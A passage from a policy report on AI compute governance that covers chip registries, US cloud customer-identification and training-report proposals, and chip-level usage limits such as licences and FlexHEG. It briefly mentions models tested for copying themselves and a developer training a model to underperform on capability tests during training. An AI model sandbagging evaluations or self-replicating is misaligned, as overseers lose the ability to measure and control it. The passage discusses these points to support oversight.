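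Resellers and shell companies are a harder problem. Belfield's registry would include a "chain of custody", in which the latest recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. An established company would then have good reason to vet its customers, but a shell company has little to lose. The Inspector General describes a buyer, supposedly based in Hong Kong, that didn't respond to a request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended adding it to BIS's public list of unverified companies, but nobody followed up. A registry would have made the missing goods easier to notice, but BIS would still have had to act. Fist and Grunewald also suggested that sellers in large deals visit the buyer's site and make the buyer promise to get a licence before reselling. The visit seems much more useful than the promise, since a shell company can sign a promise it doesn't intend to keep.

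Companies may also regard the number and location of their chips as trade secrets. Belfield recalled that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s to protect its own trade secrets. Belfield proposed inspecting only randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters. Mailing chips to an office for inspection, as Fist and Grunewald proposed, would keep inspectors out of the building. An exporters' record also reveals fairly little, because the seller already knows most of what it contains. A global registry that recorded what each chip is for would be much more intrusive.

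Foreign spies and anyone planning to steal or sabotage chips would also want the list. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a registry would reveal exactly how many chips they hold and who owns them. To reduce the risk, owners could submit only a hash of each entry combined with a secret random number, and reveal the entry if an inspector selects it for a spot check. But the regulator could then no longer search the list for suspicious patterns, such as dozens of small orders going to one address.

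Finally, governments may refuse to report to a register that foreigners control. Belfield noted that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control agreements during the Cold War, and that the IAEA took 13 years after its founding to agree on a model for inspections. Belfield proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could import the best chips only if they tracked them and accepted international safeguards. This is a strong incentive for a country that depends on imports and wants to build large data centres. It is less promising for China, which Belfield expected to stay outside the inspection agency at first. Scher and Thiergart were considering an agreement between the United States and China, but they assumed worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their estimate of under a year for a registry therefore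 covers only the technical work.

### The record clause in the Chip Security Act

A registry has come closest to adoption in a clause of the Chip Security Act, the bill on location checks. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), said that the Commerce Secretary "may" keep a record of controlled chips, with the location and current end-user of each, and may require licensed exporters to supply the information. This outlined a US registry based on exporters' records, but made it optional. The clause let the Secretary verify ownership and location in any suitable way, but did not mention serial numbers, reports of scrapped chips or random inspections.

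The clause stayed in the bill through several rewrites, although even its drafters weren't clear what it meant. An August 2025 version meant for the defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), still contained a drafter's query in brackets: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

The clause survived at least until 28 June 2026, the date of *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). By then it was broader and let the Secretary demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. That would cover many resellers that a record based on licence holders would miss. The power was still optional, and the amendment did not direct the Secretary to apply any of its rules to chips inside the United States.

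Congress doesn't appear to have voted on a stand-alone registry. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, but the bill was mainly about location checks, so the vote is weak evidence of support for a registry. BIS seems to have shown little interest in a registry. It would have received reports from approved data centres under the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule. When Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement was spread too thin, he proposed more staff, and his prepared testimony did not mention a registry.

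## 2024: the proposed US rules on cloud customers and training reports

A chip registry would show who owns each chip but not who is using it. The owner is often a cloud company, and in 2023 a Chinese firm that couldn't legally buy an H100 could still rent one, because US cloud companies had no duty to check who their customers were. In 2024 BIS proposed two rules, neither of which was finalized, that would have given the government much more information about who was using large amounts of compute. The first would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models, and the second would have required developers to report their own large training runs and computing clusters.

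### Why renting could be easier to control than selling

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies, modeled on those in banking, where firms must also report suspicious activity. At least one very large provider, Microsoft, had already called for something similar.

Egan and Heim mainly argued that a government can control rented compute more precisely than exported chips. Nobody can recall a chip after export, and a buyer can combine many small shipments into a large cluster. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, and it already knows roughly how much compute each customer uses because it bills by the chip-hour. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which a bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have imposed. They expected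 that under a ban US companies would lose market share while China developed its own capacity or found access elsewhere. They preferred identifying large customers and refusing only those on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

Full checks would apply only above a compute threshold, which a cloud company could estimate from its bills:

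operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × operations per second

On H100s, 10^25 operations take at least 2.8 million chip-hours. The chip-hours billed give only an upper limit on the compute used for the training run, because chips don't work at full speed and customers also rent them for experiments. Egan and Heim noted that a developer's total compute use may be two to four times that of the training run itself. They suggested issuing warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and ending access at 100% if the customer still hadn't passed the checks.

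They proposed setting the threshold at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of customers would have reached it at the time, and buyers of that size usually negotiate with a sales team anyway. The cloud company would verify the customer's registration, directors and main owners, and ask what the compute was for. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government, for example because the source of their money was unclear.

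Customers could still split a large job among several cloud companies. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their transactions in a similar way, and Congress made this a crime, known as structuring. Egan and Heim replied that developers prefer a single cluster with fast connections. That is a fairly good answer for 2023, but it gets weaker as training over slow connections improves. They also wanted cloud companies to compare customer records. Antitrust law might restrict this, but the companies could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers that appear on both lists.

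The banking precedent also shows how much compliance depends on enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive.

### The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers

The US proposal began as a measure against hackers who rented US servers for attacks and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 extended the checks to foreign resellers of US cloud services and called for a report whenever a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.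 The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two orders in a single proposal, published in the Federal Register on 29 January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

The proposal covered every US company that sells "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. It included US resellers, free trials and small companies, and it set no minimum amount of compute for the identity checks. This duty was much broader than the one Egan and Heim had suggested, which was light checks for all cloud customers under the 2021 order and thorough checks only for very large users.

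Each provider would write a Customer Identification Program, a document describing how it established who its customers were. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect:

- the customer's name and address, and where the customer would use the service;
- for a company, the country of registration and the beneficial owners, meaning people who control the company or own at least 25% of it;
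- the source and means of payment;
- an email address and a telephone number.

The provider would also log the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the account. It could verify identity with documents or by other means, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Its program would have to include rules for when to refuse, restrict or close an account it couldn't verify. Providers would keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and certify every year that their programs were up to date. BIS left out national identification numbers, which it considered too burdensome to verify.

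Customers were exempt if they and all their beneficial owners were US persons, a category that includes companies registered in the United States. The 25% rule left a gap, because five foreign investors could each own 20% of a US company and none would count as a beneficial owner unless they had substantial control.

Under the section on AI training, a provider would have to report any transaction that it knew could result in a foreign person training a large model of the kind described in Executive Order 14110. Providers with good security were not exempt. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't avoid reporting by deliberately not asking. The report would be due within 15 days and would identify the customer, the estimated number of operations, the dates of the run, the type of chip, and the customer's measures for protecting the finished weights.

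In one of BIS's examples, a US company that invested in a foreign developer and paid partly in cloud credits would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe the developer would use the credits to train such a model. In another, a run that started below the technical threshold would become reportable if changes during training took it above. But the proposal didn't set the threshold, which BIS meant to publish and update in separate rules. Companies therefore had to comment on the reporting duty without knowing how many customers it would cover.

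A provider could ask to be excused from the identity checks if it had a strong program for detecting abuse. The Commerce Secretary would consult the Defense Secretary, the Attorney General and the heads of homeland security and intelligence before deciding. Voluntarily helping with police investigations or joining a consortium of cloud companies that shared data on abuse would count in the provider's favour.

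The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The civil limit based on transaction value would have mattered most for AI, because a single contract for a large training run can be worth many millions of dollars.

BIS estimated the total cost to US companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. The low figure assumes 25 providers and no resellers. The high one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, most of which BIS thought were unlikely to be affected. Neither figure includes business lost to foreign competitors.

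The estimates may also be too low for the largest providers. BIS allowed 20 minutes per customer for identification, verification and record-keeping. At that rate, a provider that opened a million foreign accounts a year would need about 333,000 hours, while BIS estimated 245,229 hours for the whole industry to learn about the rule and to develop and run its programs. Automation would reduce the work considerably, and so would a compute threshold, because very few of those accounts could train a large model.

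### A start-up that rents through a reseller

Suppose a start-up in Vietnam wants to rent 2,000 H100s for 60 days. It goes to a Malaysian reseller, which rents the chips from a US cloud company. Two founders each own 40% of the start-up, and a third founder owns 20%.

Before opening the account, the Malaysian reseller would have to verify the start-up, the two larger owners, and the third founder if that person had substantial control. The US company wouldn't check the start-up itself, but it would have to make sure that the reseller had an adequate program, file an annual certification for it, and give the Commerce Department a copy of the program within ten days of a request. If it learned that the reseller was ignoring the rules, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account, and end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller didn't fix the problem.

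At full speed, the 2,000 chips could perform about 10^25 operations in 60 days. If BIS had required AI reports only above 10^26 operations, the threshold Executive Order 14110 set for developers' own reports, nobody would have had to report this run.

If the start-up then raised money and rented 30,000 chips for 120 days, the chips could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 1.2 × 10^26 at a more realistic 40% of that speed. The reseller would have 15 days to report the transaction to the US company, which would have to file the report with the Commerce Department within 30 days of the transaction.

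The start-up could keep training, because the proposal required a report and not a licence. The Commerce Secretary could later restrict or ban a foreign customer's accounts, but only on evidence of malicious cyber activity. Cloud companies would not have to comply for 180 days, by which time the 120-day run would be over. The reports would have been much more useful for learning who was training large models than for stopping a particular run.

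The start-up could also have split the job among five resellers with 6,000 chips each. Each reseller would have known who the customer was, but not necessarily about the other four contracts. BIS could have noticed the pattern only if the resellers had filed reports, and each contract was below the threshold. The data-sharing consortium might have helped, but joining was voluntary.

The start-up could have avoided these checks more simply by renting the same Nvidia hardware from a foreign cloud company. The proposal did not cover a foreign company that owned its chips and ran them abroad, and it did not treat a US company's foreign subsidiary as a US provider.

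### What companies had objected to

In September 2021, the Commerce Department asked for comments on that year's order and received 21. The January 2024 Federal Register notice summarises them without naming the commenters. Many supported record-keeping across a wide range of cloud services, and commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers. This is fairly good evidence that some of the industry did not reject customer checks at the start.

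Some commenters doubted that the measure could achieve its aim, arguing that skilled hackers would get past any identity check. Others thought the power to ban customers from certain countries would drive legitimate business to foreign cloud companies, or doubted that such bans would work. Better drafting wouldn't answer these objections. The objection about identity checks is stronger for hacking, which may need only a cheap server and a stolen credit card, than for AI training, where the customer has to pay for thousands of chips over several weeks.

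Most of the other objections concerned drafting, and BIS accepted several of them. It left foreign subsidiaries out of the rule, as commenters who addressed the point had asked, and let each company design checks suited to its own risks, as others had wanted. Companies also worried about the cost and about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. Many hoped that following good security practice would exempt them from the checks, while some thought any exemption would defeat the purpose of the order.

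The concession on subsidiaries made the proposal more acceptable, but it also made the rules easier to avoid. Commenters had argued that covering subsidiaries would exceed the 2021 order, so BIS may have had little choice. The comments came more than two years before BIS added the provisions on AI, so they don't show how companies viewed the training reports.

### The September 2024 proposal on training reports

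The January proposal would have covered foreign developers who rented chips from US companies. On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a separate rule for US developers, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have applied to US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone else in the United States, whether they rented or owned their chips.

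They would have to notify BIS if they were training a model or acquiring a cluster above the compute thresholds in Executive Order 14110, or planned to within six months. Clusters would count only if their network connections were faster than 300 gigabits a second. The smallest reportable cluster would contain about 100,000 H100s and could complete a reportable training run of 10^26 operations in just under 12 days at full speed. BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Otherwise, two developers could report figures for the same run that differed by a factor of two.

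Notices would be due every quarter. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover the company's training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. For example, BIS wanted to know whether a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, find flaws in software or copy itself. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

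The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which allows the President to survey industries that matter to national defence. BIS therefore argued that the armed forces would depend on AI models and needed to know that the models were reliable and secure. The same law would keep companies' answers confidential.

The reporting burden would have been small. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology companies, and estimated 5,000 hours of work a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time. BIS had already tried out part of the process by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Technical immaturity is therefore a poor explanation for the proposal's failure, since developers could count their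 operations and answer questions about their tests without new hardware.

Like other rules based on compute thresholds, the proposal gave BIS no independent way to check companies' answers. A company that hid a training run would have risked a penalty only if someone else revealed it. Cloud bills could have helped BIS check on developers who rented their chips, but the January proposal did not require reports on US customers. The largest developers also increasingly owned chips, for which there would be no outside bill.

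### Where the two proposals stood after January 2025

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the September proposal as not finalised in November 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 two months later, but this did not automatically cancel either proposal, because a proposed rule generally stays open until the agency finalises or withdraws it. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew either one, so both are better described as stalled than withdrawn.

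The revocation hurt the September proposal more, since the order had directed BIS to collect the reports. The Defense Production Act would still allow a similar survey if a later administration wanted one. In the January proposal, the training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers also came from the revoked order. But the basic requirement to verify foreign customers came from President Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation left in place. The administration could therefore have continued with the identity checks alone, so the loss of Executive Order 14110 doesn't explain why it didn't finish them.

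### From identifying customers to restricting them

By 2026 most of the political effort had gone into keeping Chinese companies from renting chips, which is a different aim from identifying customers. An identity rule covers all foreign customers and lets nearly all of them continue, while a restriction requires providers to get a licence for certain customers or uses, or refuse them. A restriction also pushes cloud companies to check identities, because they can't refuse a barred customer they don't recognise. But the government doesn't necessarily see the results of those checks, and it learns little about the customers who remain.

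In May 2025, BIS warned in a policy statement that companies might need a licence to supply chips to foreign cloud companies, or to support those companies, if they knew the chips would be used to train AI models for Chinese military-intelligence or weapons programmes. The statement did not create a general duty to find out how the chips would be used.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further. Existing export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and the bill would extend it to a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from elsewhere. BIS could then require a licence for renting out a chip, much as it does for exporting one. Representative Bill Huizenga argued in the House debate that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

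The bill gives the Commerce Secretary the power to regulate remote access that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, but it does not itself bar anyone and leaves BIS to write the rules. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that it concerned users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text refers to any "foreign person". The bill does not require companies to identify customers, but it covers access that a company allows through negligence, which would give cloud companies a strong reason to check.

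The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the bill's page on The Lobby, a site that tracks legislation. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it was still pending in April. The vote is strong evidence that the House wanted to restrict remote access, but it doesn't show much about support for the customer checks proposed in 2024.

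A bill introduced in June 2026 came closer to those checks but was much weaker. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said companies needed "legal clarity" to do so. Reporting would be voluntary, whereas the 2024 proposal would have made it compulsory, with criminal penalties.

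BIS issued a rule in November 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese firms, without waiting for the Senate. The rule controls the export of chips, not their rental, which may be why BIS could issue it under existing law. The idea for the rule may have come from elsewhere in the government. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

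The 2026 rule followed suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, was selling Chinese companies remote access to US AI chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The 2024 proposal would probably not have covered such a business. If Megaspeed owned its chips and ran them outside the United States, it was neither a US cloud company nor a reseller for one. The 2026 rule can reach such a company through its chip supplier. But the start-up in Vietnam could still rent 30,000 chips without anyone having to tell the US government, if it had no Chinese parent company.

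## 2024 to 2026: usage limits built into chips

Rules on cloud customers do little about a company that owns its chips and runs them abroad. From January 2024, researchers designed limits that would stay with a chip wherever it went. The chip would stop, slow down or lose its fast connections unless a regulator kept approving its use. No government appears to have required such a limit, though the US and British governments showed some interest.

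When BIS revised its chip export controls in October 2023, it asked for proposals for technical features that could support the controls. Two think-tank reports followed in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, made the general case for controls built into chips and recommended "operating licences" for data-centre chips. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, examined expiring licences and limits on which chips an owner can link together.

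### Licences that expire

An operating licence is a signed message that lets one chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. CNAS compared it to the licence keys that unlock commercial software. If smugglers take a chip, it stops working once its licence runs out, so a regulator who learns of the smuggling doesn't need to find the chip or send it a signal.

In RAND's version, called Offline Licensing, an unlicensed chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to activate extra features on processors they already own. The comparison shows that the basic mechanism works commercially, but it is weaker evidence that the lock would be secure. A smuggler has no legal way to get a licence, and so has a much stronger reason to attack the lock than an Intel customer who can pay for the feature.

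Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, described the simplest usage limit he could devise. A manufacturer could add it through a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold. Each licence would allow a number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work. Every AI chip can count these, and they convert easily into running time. But they are a poor measure of work, because a chip waiting for data can use up its allowance about as fast as one training a model.

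Suppose a company in Malaysia owns 1,000 H100s and its regulator issues licences for a month at a time. Under Petrie's design, one cycle would go roughly like this:

1. The company collects the chips' identity numbers and a signed report from each chip, which shows its firmware version and the licences it has used. It sends these to the regulator, perhaps with the chips' location and purpose. If the chips have no internet connection, it can do this by email.
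2. The regulator checks that the company may still use the chips. If an inspection has found that some are missing, it refuses licences for those.
3. For each remaining chip, the regulator writes a small file with the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a month takes about 4.4 × 10^15 cycles. The regulator signs the file with its private key and sends it back.
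4. When the chip starts up, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It then checks the regulator's signature, its own identity number, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
5. The chip permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
6. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and checks its memory for another valid licence. If there isn't one, it shows an error message and does no more computing until the company supplies one.

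Step 5 requires memory that the owner can't reset. Petrie suggested using the microscopic fuses in which a chip records the oldest firmware version it may load, and guessed that tens or hundreds of them might be free. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences and more than eight years with monthly ones. But longer licences make the system slower to stop chips in an emergency, because a chip with a new monthly licence can run for another month after the regulator stops issuing them. An owner who had saved up licences could continue for even longer, so Petrie suggested that regulators require proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing more.

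Alternatively, the chip can generate a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. The chip then needs no record of old licences, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

### Off-switches throughout the chip

A firmware lock depends on a single check, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to unlock every chip of the same model. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed spreading the check over thousands of small circuits. Each circuit would verify its own licence and control a simple step the chip needs, such as sending data left or right. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the rest of the chip. The circuits would contain only the regulator's public key, so they would hold no secret to steal.

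Petrie estimated that each circuit would need about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would add 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors of an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once engineers add the tamper protections used in payment cards. But even if each circuit were five times as large, they would add only 2.5%, so Ansari's objection is mainly about cost.

The number of licences could be a bigger practical problem. If a million chips each had 1,000 circuits, and each circuit needed two licences a day, the regulator would have to sign two billion licences a day. Servers could sign them automatically, but the signing keys would be in constant use, so they would be harder to protect than keys kept in a vault.

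The design also requires new chips, so, like a new registry, it would not cover those already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that existing chips will continue to provide a significant share of the world's compute for a long time.

Stopping a chip completely also stops any harmless work on it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to slow down AI work in particular. They simulated an Nvidia A100 running parts of language models and restricted its L2 cache, a fast memory that all the chip's cores share. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the processing of a user's prompt by 80%, with almost no effect on how fast the chip generated the answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the generation of the answer instead. The chip settled at its new speed within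 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

These controls would need very little extra circuitry, and similar parts are already common in processors. But Ma, Forzani and colleagues simulated only inference, not training, and they leave open who would trigger the slowdown and when. They were also more concerned with a misbehaving AI model than with a smuggler. They assume that nobody can alter the chip itself, which is the hardest thing to guarantee in export control.

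### Limits on linking chips

RAND's second mechanism, the "Fixed Set", would allow fast connections only within a pod, a group of chips approved in advance. The owner could still run finished models or do small projects, but couldn't easily combine thousands of chips to train a large model. Ansari writes that BIS, in its 2023 request for comments, raised a version that would limit connections outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second. The H100 normally connects at 900 gigabytes a second.

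A limit like this affects training much more than inference. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a pod of 128 chips with just enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text. Even 100,000 tokens a second take up less than a megabyte. When a model is trained across several pods, the pods have to share their adjustments to the model's weights. For a model with 10 billion weights and two bytes per adjustment, that is 20 gigabytes. If each pod were limited to 1 gigabyte a second, sending them would take 20 seconds. If a training step normally takes a few seconds and the pods share adjustments after every step, training would become several times slower.

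Developers can get around this by sharing adjustments less often. INTELLECT-1, a model trained across several continents, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. On that schedule, a 20-second transfer would add less than 1% to the training time. A model with a trillion weights would need 33 minutes for each transfer, so the limit would still seriously delay the largest models unless developers compressed the data or the limit applied to each chip separately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the long-term usefulness of linking limits "increasingly questionable" for this reason.

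Ansari found no study of how low the limit would have to be to prevent the largest training runs, or of whether scientific computing could continue under it. He rates limits on linking chips as "speculative", the lowest of his four grades, when they are built into the chip itself. He rates limits on the data centre's own network as "near-term", and Scher and Thiergart think these would need only minor changes to existing equipment. But inspectors would have to visit and monitor the site, which makes such limits more suitable for a treaty than for finding smuggled chips.

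*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a feature for checking how chips are connected could also help protect model weights from theft. That could give cloud companies their own reason to want the feature, which they lack for most usage limits.

### Counting operations

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes giving each chip a budget of operations that only a central authority could renew. Governments could then pause large training runs by withholding renewals.

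An H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and network traffic, and a manufacturer could add a licence-set limit on those counts. These counters are the cheapest meter, but Ansari considers them the weakest against an owner trying to cheat, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them.

Even an accurate counter can't by itself enforce a limit on training runs. In a run of 10^25 operations on 10,000 H100s, each chip works at full speed for about 12 days. A chip that spends 12 days on small, unrelated jobs reaches the same total. To tell the two cases apart, the system has to track which chips contributed to which model and avoid counting the same work twice when one chip passes its results to another. A simple budget for each chip would therefore either allow the large run or stop the small jobs as well.

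Fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to Ansari, so a compute budget large enough for ordinary business use would also let someone fine-tune a model for a harmful purpose.

### FlexHEG: a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, based on an idea by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the checks without destroying the device, and that the people in charge be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues published an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, then commissioned a three-part study, which appeared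 in April 2025.

The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), describes a second processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. This "guarantee processor" can read all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip. It can sign a statement about the chip's work, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number. It can also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices can run it.

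Blocking forbidden work would be optional. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of governments could write the rules and distribute them in firmware updates. The owner would have to install updates by regular deadlines, perhaps every three months, or the guarantee processor would stop the chip.

A sealed enclosure would hold both processors and the chip's memory. If someone tried to open it, sensors would trigger a system that erases the secret keys and, in some versions, burns fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues wanted this system to be completely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

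The flexibility is useful because a limit permanently built into a chip would soon be out of date. A FlexHEG rule could, for instance, require tests of a model's abilities during training and stop the run if the scores were too high. The hardware could confirm that the tests were run, but a developer might train the model to score low on purpose. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

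Metering needs many of these processors to work together. The study's second part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), works through an example of counting operations across many chips. It also describes a version that reuses the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of a cluster. This version could cost less, because a manufacturer might be able to add it without redesigning the AI chip. Baker and colleagues agree that owners could fit some versions to existing chips, although the strongest would need new hardware around the chip.

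Putting all the checks in one place makes them easier to protect, but one successful attack on the guarantee processor defeats the whole system. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a second processor. Repairs could also be awkward, because somebody would have to replace any enclosure with a failed chip or open it under supervision. If 5% of chips fail each year, as Fist and Grunewald estimated, and each enclosure holds eight, about a third of the enclosures would have at least one failed chip within a year.

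### Prototypes, money and overdue forecasts

Existing chips have much of what a basic licence needs. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 checks its firmware before starting and blocks older versions. The chip can also identify itself through attestation. Petrie couldn't tell how much secure memory was free for recording used licences. The H100 has no code to enforce a licence and lacks strong protection against an owner who tampers with the hardware.

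Several estimates of how long the work would take have now come due, at least in part:

| Estimate | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie: proof of concept for firmware licences in 3 months | April 2024 | July 2024 |
| Petrie: firmware licences on new and existing chips in 12 months, at best | April 2024 | April 2025 |
| CNAS: adequate hardware security in 18 months to 4 years | January 2024 | July 2025 to January 2028 |
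| Petrie: a more secure hardware version in 2 to 4 years | April 2024 | April 2026 to April 2028 |
| Scher and Thiergart: one kind of FlexHEG designed and tested in under 2 years | November 2024 | November 2026 |

The best-case date for firmware licences for AI chips has passed, and no manufacturer appears to have released any. In April 2026, Ansari still rated hardware licences, metering and FlexHEG as "requires R&D", a grade for ideas without working prototypes. In July 2026, Ma, Forzani and colleagues described enforcement mechanisms as still largely policy proposals.

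The estimates assumed that somebody would start work, and CNAS's estimate depended on serious effort from leading chip companies, so the missed dates don't show that the designs were impossible. If those companies began in December 2026 and took 18 months to four years, they would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Ansari reports an estimate that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

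The known funding may have been enough for a prototype, but it was far too little to develop a leading AI chip. Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI, offered $2 million to $10 million in total in *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals apparently from 2025. It asked for prototypes of Petrie's and RAND's licence designs, or for new designs that fixed their flaws. It was also considering a grant of $2 million to $10 million to start an organisation that would build working FlexHEGs within two to three years.

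### Can the owner break the lock?

A usage limit has to hold even if the person who has the chip tries to defeat it. But the H100's security features mainly protect cloud customers from one another. Ansari reports that RAND found they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Researchers have published attacks that break the protections of commercial secure enclaves when the attacker holds the hardware. Ansari describes a series of flaws in Intel's SGX, one of the best-known enclaves, and notes that such systems generally aren't designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A manufacturer can fix some flaws with an update, but others remain until it replaces the chip.

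The designers reply that the lock doesn't have to be perfect. CNAS distinguished owners who make little effort to break the rules from those who cheat secretly and those who cheat openly. Longview Philanthropy thinks that the first group hardly needs such controls and that hardware probably can't stop a hostile government that cheats openly. It thinks the controls are most useful for deterring secret cheating, because even a moderate chance of leaving evidence may put off an owner who fears discovery. This works well for a data centre that inspectors visit, but less well for smuggled chips, which nobody will inspect.

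How well locks deter chip smuggling depends on the cost of breaking each one. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* puts the price of 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. Unlocking a smuggled chip for $2,500 would add only 10% to that price, and many buyers would probably pay it. Petrie's 2025 design is meant to withstand a secret project with a $1 billion budget that wants to use at least 10,000 chips. After buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the project would have $75,000 per chip left to break the locks. A chip with thousands of separate circuits might be enough to defeat the project, but nobody has built and tested one.

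An attacker could also change the design before the factory makes the chips, which would affect every chip in the series. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ways to detect this and concluded that no single one is sufficient. Foreign buyers also can't easily confirm that a chip contains only the controls its manufacturer has disclosed.

### Who could switch the chips off?

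Whoever renews the licences can shut down data centres in other countries by refusing to renew them. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disabling and expects countries that import chips to resist it. A government could also use licences against its own critics, or large AI companies could lobby for rules that keep chips from academics and smaller competitors. If an accident destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the licensed chips would eventually stop working.

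CNAS answered part of this objection by arguing that licences require neither secret monitoring nor "back doors". Users would know about the control, and the regulator wouldn't need access to their data. This is a good reply to fears of spying, but it doesn't help a buyer who is worried about being cut off, because a control that users know about could still disable their chips. Nvidia has also objected publicly to kill switches in its chips.

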